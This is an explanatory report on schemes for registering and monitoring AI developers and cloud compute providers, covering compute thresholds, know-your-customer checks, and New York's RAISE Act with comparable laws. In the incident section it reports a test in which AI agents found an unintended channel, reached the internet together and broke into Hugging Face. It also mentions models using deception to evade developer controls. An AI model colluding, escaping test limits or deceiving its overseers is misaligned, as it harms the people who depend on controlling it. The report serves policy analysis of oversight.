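# Registering and monitoring selected classes of AI developers and compute providers

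## What does it mean to register or monitor one class of AI actors?

Schemes for registering or monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) companies require only a selected group of them to identify themselves to a public authority or give it information. The group may be the developers of the largest models, the firms that rent out computing power, or the data centres that serve customers from particular countries. Most of these schemes are recent. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register before the start of 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). On 16 November, the US Department of Commerce released a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

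One objection to covering only a selected group is that companies can leave the group or conceal what they do, so the activity continues unobserved. Supporters reply that an authority that only monitors a few important companies still learns something it could not otherwise know. Both claims depend on who supplies computing power to whom and on what each type of scheme requires of companies.

### The supply chain, and why governments watch compute

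The AI supply chain begins with chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon. Data centre operators house thousands of chips and provide electricity, cooling and network connections. Cloud providers rent out the chips over the internet, usually by the hour, and often own the data centres as well. Resellers take capacity in bulk and rent it to their own customers, so the owner of a chip may not know who is using it. The developer, at the end of the chain, trains a model (adjusts its internal settings by running it over large amounts of data) and then runs it for users, which is called inference.

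One company can have several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents them out and develops models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rule for cloud providers therefore reaches OpenAI through the companies it rents from, but it reaches Google's own models only if in-house use counts as providing compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that it should count, because a large technology company could otherwise avoid the rules by not classifying itself as a customer.

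Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, attracts regulators because it is easier to observe than any other input to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four relevant properties. Compute is detectable, because large clusters of chips fill industrial buildings and draw megawatts of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a small number of firms dominate its supply chain. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree, since a published method is easy to copy. The paper gives the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

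Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also notes Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million "H100-equivalents" of compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. This unit expresses all chips as multiples of one Nvidia model, the H100. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world total had by then passed 15 million. On those figures, which carry wide margins, a register of the five leading developers would miss more than half of all AI compute. A register of the five largest owners would cover far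 more of it but provide much less information about what runs there. Sastry and colleagues likewise note that surveillance from outside can find a data centre without revealing which models are inside, or even whether its work is AI. They also warn that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that the right threshold changes as algorithms improve.

### From 10^26 operations to a number of chips

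Laws and proposals usually state their thresholds in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. New York's law and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

The number means little until somebody converts it into hardware. Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, using a shortcut that skips zeros; without the shortcut the figure halves, to about 10^15 a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose they achieve 40% of the peak, which is an assumption and not a figure from Nvidia. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one chip performs

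10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by that gives roughly 29,000 chips. At 30% utilisation the run would need about 39,000, and at 50% about 23,000. The H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, and New York's threshold counts 8-bit operations the same as those on longer numbers, so a developer working entirely in 8-bit could reach the threshold with half as many chips.

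Such a cluster is hard to overlook. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 29,000 chips would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling. The run would take about 69 million chip-hours. It would cost about $184 million at the $2.65 an hour that Spheron (2026), a chip rental firm, listed in November, though a customer of that size would probably pay less.

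The sum is now modest for the largest companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and estimates its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of that capacity for one run at the same efficiency, it would have reached 10^26 operations in under two days. Many more companies can therefore afford to cross a threshold that no known model had reached when it was set, even though the law has not changed.

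Cloud providers are useful sources of information because they can also do the calculation in reverse, estimating operations from chip-hours. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses total operations as its threshold because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert. The bill alone gives only an upper limit. A bill for 69 million chip-hours could represent anything up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and the provider needs some measure of utilisation to narrow the estimate. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the European Commission's research centre, treats this hardware-based estimate as one of two methods. The other starts from the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model.

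### Four duties

Registration requires an actor to identify itself to an authority as a member of the covered class. New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), is close to the minimum. A developer files its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the state publishes a list.

Reporting goes further by requiring the company to send the authority specified information about its activity, once or at intervals. Under Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, companies had to notify the government of planned or current training runs above the threshold and share their safety test results.

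Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which Egan and Heim borrow from banking, require the compute provider to establish who its customers are. The customers being monitored may never file anything with the state themselves. Heim and colleagues distinguish a still lighter arrangement, in which the provider keeps usage records and hands them over only when legally required, for example in response to a warrant.

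A licence requirement bans an activity unless an authority permits it. Sastry and colleagues describe proposals to require developers to get a licence before they use large amounts of compute. They also report objections that licensing can shut out competitors, centralise power, and give established firms a chance to capture the regulator.

By definition, registration, reporting and KYC checks only let a government observe AI actors, while a licence requirement restricts them. Actual schemes blur this distinction. New York forbids a large developer to operate its model in the state without a current filing, so registration there is a condition of doing business, although the section of the law has no step at which an official approves or refuses. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, reject licensing and mandatory standards for the national registers they propose.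 Yet they would also fine developers a percentage of turnover for failing to register, and would require third parties to use only registered models. The second measure would severely restrict developers that did not register. Egan and Heim want the government to be able to make providers refuse customers of concern, which would turn an identity check into a control on access.

This matters for the claim about displacement because a company has more reason to leave the class the more it stands to lose by staying. Filing an address takes a little staff time, while waiting for a licence may end the whole project. Companies' expectations also matter. McKernon and colleagues list as a benefit of registers that governments can use them to identify the models subject to regulation and write new rules for them. A company that reads this may reasonably treat registration as the first stage of regulation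 and respond to the later stages in advance. A scheme that only observes may therefore still change behaviour if the companies in it expect it to go further.

### Drawing the boundary

A law or rule can define the covered class by size, role, ownership or location. New York uses size, placing its heavier duties on developers that pass 10^26 operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Heim and colleagues use role, and would place duties on compute providers, whoever their customers are. The Commerce Department's November rule uses ownership, singling out customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia uses location. Its trade minister has announced that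 data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Biden's order defined one class by use. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. By the arithmetic above, 29 chips, or four servers, would reach that threshold in a hundred days. The argument that compute is visible, costly and concentrated hardly applies to four servers, so the authority would depend almost entirely on developers coming forward.

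Every criterion for defining the class leaves a different loophole. A developer can shrink a training run to avoid a size threshold, a parent company can sell a subsidiary, and a data centre operator can build across a border. Drafters often combine criteria to close some of these loopholes, but this makes the rule harder to apply.

### Four responses, and what a register can show

A company in a covered class can carry on as before. It can reduce the activity by cancelling a training run or making it smaller. It can move the activity to an actor, place or method outside the class, which is called displacement. Or it can stay in the class and hide what it does, which is called evasion.

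Moving AI work to another country is often legal, or at least appears so at the time. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, though it does not measure the size of this market. Sastry and colleagues mention hiding data centres underground or inside other industrial facilities. A customer could also split one training run among several cloud providers so that each sees an amount below the threshold, which is one reason for providers to share information, as Egan and Heim recommend.

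A register can reveal little about whether companies responded to a scheme by stopping an activity, moving it or hiding it. Suppose a class of companies carries out 100 units of some activity before the scheme begins, and a year later the register shows 70. The companies may have stopped 10 units, moved 12 and hidden 8, but other combinations would produce the same figure.

| What happened to the missing 30 | Stopped | Moved | Hidden | Register shows | Activity still going on |
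|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ended | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| A mixture | 10 | 12 | 8 | 70 | 90 |
| None of it ended | 0 | 18 | 12 | 70 | 100 |

An official who has only the register cannot tell which row describes what happened. In the first row, a real decline of 30% coincided with the scheme, while in the last there was no real decline and the official knew less than before.

A measure of total activity from a source other than the companies' own filings would show how much activity had ended and how much had continued unreported. If the total were 90, the official would know that 10 units had ended and 20 were continuing unreported. To tell how many of those 20 had moved and how many were hidden, the official would also need to measure activity at companies outside the class. If activity there had risen by 12, and nothing else explained the rise, the remaining 8 units would probably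 be hidden. But a selective scheme collects no data from those companies, which is where activity would move.

The official also needs a baseline from before the duty began. The example included one, the figure of 100, but a register that opens on the day the duty begins has no data for the previous year, and companies may have changed their behavior between the announcement and the first filing.

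Even with a baseline, the earlier level may be the wrong comparison in an industry that grows this fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the activity in the example would have doubled to 200 units without the scheme, the gap is 130 units rather than 30, and even an increase to 150 on the register could hide a good deal of movement. Estimating what would have happened without the scheme requires a comparison group of similar companies that it does not cover.

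Displacement can distort that comparison. If the uncovered companies start at 50 units and absorb the 12 that moved, they rise to 62. An analyst who compares the fall of 30 in the class with the rise of 12 outside it will conclude that the scheme cut activity by 42 units, when the covered companies stopped only 10. The comparison group has to be one to which the activity could not easily have moved, and such a group is hard to find for services that customers can rent over the internet from another country.

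## How would cloud providers identify and report their largest customers?

A cloud provider's billing records show AI activity whether or not developers report it. Know-your-customer (KYC) schemes would link those records to verified customer names and, in some cases, require providers to send them to the government. Egan and Heim designed such a scheme for the few customers who train the largest models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed another that would cover every foreign customer of American cloud providers.

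### From a large order to a government report

Egan and Heim argue against banning Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips online. A government cannot recall a chip after export, but a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can limit or end the rental at any time. They expect American providers would lose business under a ban while China built up its own supply.

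The proposed reporting threshold is about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time, so that only a handful of developers would qualify. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the paperwork would be a small expense for a customer with that kind of budget. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if better algorithms achieved the same results with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

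A provider cannot know in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim think this matters little, because customers usually order thousands of linked chips through a sales team, so the provider learns of the order early. If a customer buys compute gradually, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

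The count is rough because it includes everything the customer runs. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times that of the final training run, because of trials and refinements. A customer with 10^26 operations on its account may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to half of that. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because they think most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. But a company that only runs a finished model for its users can also pass the threshold, and they leave open how to treat this kind of use, known as inference.

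When a customer approaches the threshold, the provider identifies it. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number and the names of its directors and board members. Its key staff and beneficial owners give their full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider checks all this against government registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.

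The provider then keeps a record of each decision to grant or refuse compute and watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose. It reports a customer to the government only if the customer matches a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations under special export restrictions
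- strong links to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than the leading models need

An American developer with known investors and a typical order size for the industry would match none of these. The government would learn about suspicious customers, but it would not get a complete list of companies above the threshold unless it asked for one.

The last step is to refuse service. Egan and Heim would require a licence before a provider could supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. They would also let the government order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that had violated the scheme. Providers that deliberately ignored their duties would face penalties, and employees who reported them might receive a reward.

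### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues give providers a wider set of jobs. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they preserve information that investigators may need after an accident or a crime. Verification takes more effort, because the provider must compare what a customer declares with what its machines are doing. If a developer says it trained several small models, the provider checks whether the pattern of use fits that claim or looks more like one large run. As enforcers, providers could withhold compute until a developer proved that it had notified the government.

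How well cloud providers could do these jobs depends on what they can observe. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, billing address, card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
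| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, with some loss of performance |
| Measurements inside each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, with some loss of performance |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No | Does not apply |

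A customer's identity is the easiest information to falsify, and the amount of compute used is the hardest. A provider may therefore know that a customer has used 10^26 operations but be wrong about who that customer is. This is why ownership checks make up so much of Egan and Heim's scheme.

A provider can also estimate operations more accurately if it has access to the counters inside its chips, which record how many instructions the chips have carried out. The provider then does not have to guess how hard the chips were working, but it still cannot tell from the counters which operations contributed to a particular model.

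The provider would have to read the customer's code or data to answer questions about content, such as whether a developer used DNA sequences or ran a required safety test. Cloud contracts generally forbid this, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible. The same technology might allow a protected area of the chip to certify one fact about a training run, such as which data went into it, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

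### Telling training from other work

A provider that reports training runs has to distinguish them from inference, which can use as much compute. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Inference for a service that answers users' questions has to communicate with the outside world constantly.

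Heim and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on an MIT dataset with technical records of over 3,000 computing jobs. The classifiers sorted AI jobs among ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Identifying a model's architecture is a different task from distinguishing training from inference, so this figure does not show how accurately a provider could identify a reportable run. The conditions were also favourable, because in most research of this kind, according to Heim and colleagues, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware.

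Even 95% accuracy might be too low. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 large rentals, of which 20 are training runs above the threshold, and its classifier misses 5% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other rentals. It will catch 19 of the 20 runs but also flag 49 of the other 980 rentals, so 72% of its 68 reports will concern customers who did nothing reportable. Heim and colleagues would therefore combine the classifier with customers' own declarations and have staff follow up doubtful cases before anyone informs a regulator.

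Customers could try to disguise training as another kind of workload. Heim and colleagues believe the lost efficiency would deter many of them when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, but they expect the incentive to disguise training to grow as models become more profitable. Honest developers also make classification harder, because each change in training methods or hardware alters the patterns that the classifier has learned.

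### One run, three providers

A customer who uses several providers poses a harder problem. Such a customer could, for example, divide the run of 10^26 operations from the earlier calculation equally among three providers.

| | Whole run | Each provider's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented for 100 days | 29,000 | 9,600 |
| Chip-hours billed | 69 million | 23 million |
| Bill at $2.65 an hour | $184 million | $61 million |
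| Operations at 40% of peak speed | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Operations if the chips had run at peak speed | 2.5 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 |

Each provider sees a third of the threshold, which is too little to set off even the 50% warning. A cautious provider that based its warnings on peak speed would calculate 83% and raise both warnings, but it would also raise the 50% warning for any customer who rented about 5,800 chips for a hundred days, whatever the work. In either case, the provider could not tell that two competitors had received similar orders.

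Splitting a training run across providers is inconvenient for the developer. Egan and Heim point out that developers want one large cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly. If the developer instead uses the providers one after another, each hosts a very large cluster for a short time, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total.

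Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the training compute of the last, so with a threshold just above today's models, the developer would have to find more than ten large providers. That holds for a run of 10^27 operations against a threshold of 10^26, but three providers are more than enough for a run that only just reaches the threshold, as in the example. The protection is strongest for runs far above the threshold, which will become common only if training runs keep growing as they expect.

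A government office or a body that the providers set up together would have to receive all three records to add up the shares. Providers would also have to report customers well below the threshold. If they reported everyone above 10^25 operations, all three would report this customer, and the shares would add up to 10^26. The customer would need more than ten providers to keep every share of the run below 10^25. But the list of customers would be much longer, because 10^25 operations takes about 2,900 chips for a hundred days and costs $18 million.

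Providers would also have to keep comparable records. A developer might rent through three subsidiaries, so every provider would need to trace ownership to the same parent company and record it in the same way. Providers would also need to use the same method to convert chip-hours into operations, and add them up over the same period. Even a correct total would show only that a group of companies had used 10^26 operations, possibly on three unrelated projects. To find out whether the work was related, the office could question the customer. It could also examine data traffic, which providers already meter. According to Heim and colleagues, this traffic can indicate whether machines outside a cluster took part in the same job.

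Competition law complicates any exchange between the providers themselves, since they would be telling rivals about their customers. Egan and Heim want the antitrust authorities to publish guidance. They cite an earlier statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique for finding the entries two parties' lists have in common without revealing the rest. It could identify a shared customer, but the providers would still need a way to add up that customer's compute use.

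### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Commerce Department first took up identity checks for cloud customers because of hacking. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, often through resellers who kept no record of their identity, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added requirements covering foreign resellers and large training runs. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposes a single rule to carry out both orders.

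The proposal selects customers by nationality and sets no minimum size for identity checks, so a foreigner on a free trial of one small server would need to be checked, as would a foreign company renting 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim had suggested using both nationality and amount of compute, with light checks for all foreign customers under the 2021 order and thorough checks for customers above a compute threshold.

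Every American provider would write a customer identification programme describing how it checks customers. It would collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. It would verify the identity of foreign customers and beneficial owners, and decide in advance what to do if verification failed, such as refusing the account. It would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account. Each year it would certify to the Department that the programme was up to date and report how often it had been unable to verify someone.

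Providers would verify only foreign customers, but they would decide who was foreign using basic, unverified details collected from every customer. A foreign customer who passed for an American would therefore avoid verification. The Bureau recognised this weakness and asked the public whether the details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

A provider would also have to report any transaction that it knew, or had reason to know, could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and state that the training run existed. The Department left the technical definition of such a model, which might include an amount of compute, to later notices. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the definition could cover every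 sufficiently large model. Providers would not have to report training runs by American developers, but Biden's order required those developers to report large runs themselves.

The proposal treats American resellers as providers. Foreign resellers would need their own identification programmes, and an American provider would have to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller had failed to maintain one. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers do not count as American providers, because several commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's service might still count as a foreign reseller, but one that sold its own capacity could fall outside the scheme.

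The Department could also restrict customers through what the proposal calls "special measures". After an investigation, it could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of malicious use. It could do the same for people in a country if a significant number of people there used American cloud services for attacks or supplied them to attackers, so customers could lose access because of what others in their country had done. The measure would take effect 30 days after publication.

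The Department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction that the training reports and the checks on foreign resellers were based on, but left in place Trump's own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks and the special measures. The Department's November 2026 rule on computing rented to Chinese companies relies on export controls instead.

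### Objections to the checks

The proposal summarises 21 public comments that the Department received after an earlier notice in September 2021. The comments concern identity checks and special measures because the provisions on AI training came later.

Some commenters thought the identity checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied only indirectly, by letting each provider adapt its checks to the risks it faces, and did not estimate how many attackers the checks would catch. The objection is weaker against Egan and Heim's scheme, because an attacker who needs one server can try again under another name, while a customer who needs thousands of chips usually has to negotiate for them.

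Most commenters also worried about cost. The Department responded by dropping a requirement to verify national identity numbers, allowing American resellers to adopt their supplier's programme, and offering exemptions to providers with good security practices. It estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would be affected. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud services. A company would spend $9,440 writing a programme, then between about $8,800 and $78,600 a year checking new accounts and keeping the programme current.

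These annual figures assume that a company checks only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at $39 each. A provider that had to check a million would pay $39 million. A scheme with a high compute threshold avoids most of this expense because it covers few customers.

Some commenters wanted the rules to respect European and Californian data protection law, while many others wanted American police to regain access to internet registration data that European law had made harder to obtain. The Department answered that the information it required was either unprotected or exempt. Heim and colleagues are less confident because the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that if a customer's country is an American ally, providers could report the customer to that country's government, which could then share information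 with the United States. They also note that privacy law protects individuals more than companies, so a scheme limited to frontier developers would raise fewer problems.

Other commenters predicted that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. The Department partly accepted this version of the displacement claim. Before imposing a measure, it would have to consider whether American providers would suffer a significant competitive disadvantage. Egan and Heim make the same prediction about their own scheme if the United States acts alone. They propose persuading other countries to adopt similar rules and, if necessary, withholding chips from those that refuse. The prediction rests on argument so far, since the Department's summary of the comments doesn't estimate how many customers would leave, and Heim and colleagues call for research into how readily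 companies would move to avoid oversight.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent compute to AI developers while also building their own models. A provider that asks what a customer plans to train, and then monitors the work, may therefore learn something useful about a competitor. The provider already knows how many chips the customer rents, so the additional risk comes from the statement of purpose and close technical monitoring. The Commerce proposal would let only employees who need the identity records see them. Heim and colleagues want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and they mention other industries that restrict how a platform's owner may compete on it.

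Heim and colleagues also regard close ties between provider and developer as a danger. When a provider has invested in its customer, both gain from rapid progress and neither has much reason to report a violation. When a company trains models in its own data centres, there is no separate provider to carry out the checks. For these companies, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections by the regulator and protection for whistleblowers.

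## Which AI developers must register or report, and what do they file?

Governments can also place duties directly on developers, which covers those that own their data centres. New York, California, Illinois, the European Union and China have adopted such rules. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act includes an explicit register of companies.

### New York's two tests

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the draft imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More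 Closely with California*.

The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A developer therefore qualifies from the first day of a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust an existing model through further training.

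The second test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if its group's revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The group includes every company under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the test by moving its AI research into a subsidiary. The definition of "person" also includes a group acting in concert, so several companies that shared one training run might count as a single developer.

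The Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, so a developer that serves customers there is covered even if its offices are in Texas or France. To avoid coverage, the developer would have to keep the model out of the state. The Act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and the work of Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

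### What New York's developers file

The compute test alone brings two main filing duties, and the revenue test adds the rest.

| Filing | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Timing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | By the model's release | Everyone |
| Critical safety incident report | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours | State officials |
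| Safety framework | No | Yes | Yearly review | Everyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Every three months | State officials |
| Disclosure statement (registration) | No | Yes | Every two years | State officials, who publish a list of filers |

Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In its statement, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more. A developer must renew its statement early if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

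The law does not require the statement to mention compute, chips, data centres or model names, although DIGIT may ask for more. The register will therefore identify companies without showing how much AI work they do. Developers decide for themselves whether they have passed 10^26 operations. National Law Review advises them to write a memorandum recording their assumptions about compute, but a company that concludes it is below the threshold does not have to send it to anyone.

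Registered developers also pay DIGIT's running costs in "pro rata" shares. The law does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and the shares were equal, six developers would pay $1 million each, while five would pay $1.2 million each. Registered developers would therefore have a financial reason to want their competitors to register too.

The public safety framework describes how a large developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release a model. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or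 from a model evading control. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years.

The quarterly summaries cover models that developers use internally, including unreleased ones. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, observes that laboratories often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. A public register of released models would miss these. Under the Department's current guidance, the developer has 30 days after the quarter ends to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made. Officials therefore depend on the developer to choose suitable tests. Narayan proposes sharing the confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

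### Which incidents count

A developer must file an incident report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to DIGIT gives the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can add to it later.

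Few events qualify. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned internal settings), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

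If thieves copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable under the first item.

The last item excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This could matter in a case like the one Narayan describes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the same thing happened in New York in 2027, with no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to elicit that deception, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each point,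 and 72 hours leaves little time to settle them.

### Penalties and staff

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report within 72 hours, but the section on penalties sets no fine for failing to report.

DIGIT can fine a developer that fails to register $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, or 0.07% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million line. The attorney general might also treat the missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which could make the total penalty much larger. However, the New York State Senate's published text applies the daily penalty to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act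 does not define. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers.

The offices responsible are new. The radio station WRFA reported in September 2026 that DIGIT had appointed its first full-time employee and would hire more. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks.

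### California, Illinois, Europe and China

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers also send the Office confidential summaries of risks from internal use, according to a digest by the California Legislature. The law prescribes no particular safety standard, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly; developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

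California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, so its Office of Emergency Services has no register of the companies that should be watching for incidents. Published frameworks identify some of them, but if the office receives no incident reports, it has no full list of companies to check. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent compliance audits, which could find failures that developers left out of their own reports.

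The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this term and similar ones in other laws are not synonymous. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

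China bases its filing requirement on a service's influence on the public. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms must file if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Within ten working days of launch, they must submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. A popular video app can qualify even if it used very little training compute, but a laboratory that keeps a huge model for internal use has no public service to file. In 2023 China extended the filing duty to generative AI services with the same public influence and required them to undergo a security assessment.

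| Scheme | Covered class | Main filing | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Company details, incidents, risk summaries | DIGIT | List of companies, frameworks, model reports |
| California | Same thresholds | Incidents, risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks, model reports |
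| European Union | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Notification of the model, serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | List of models |
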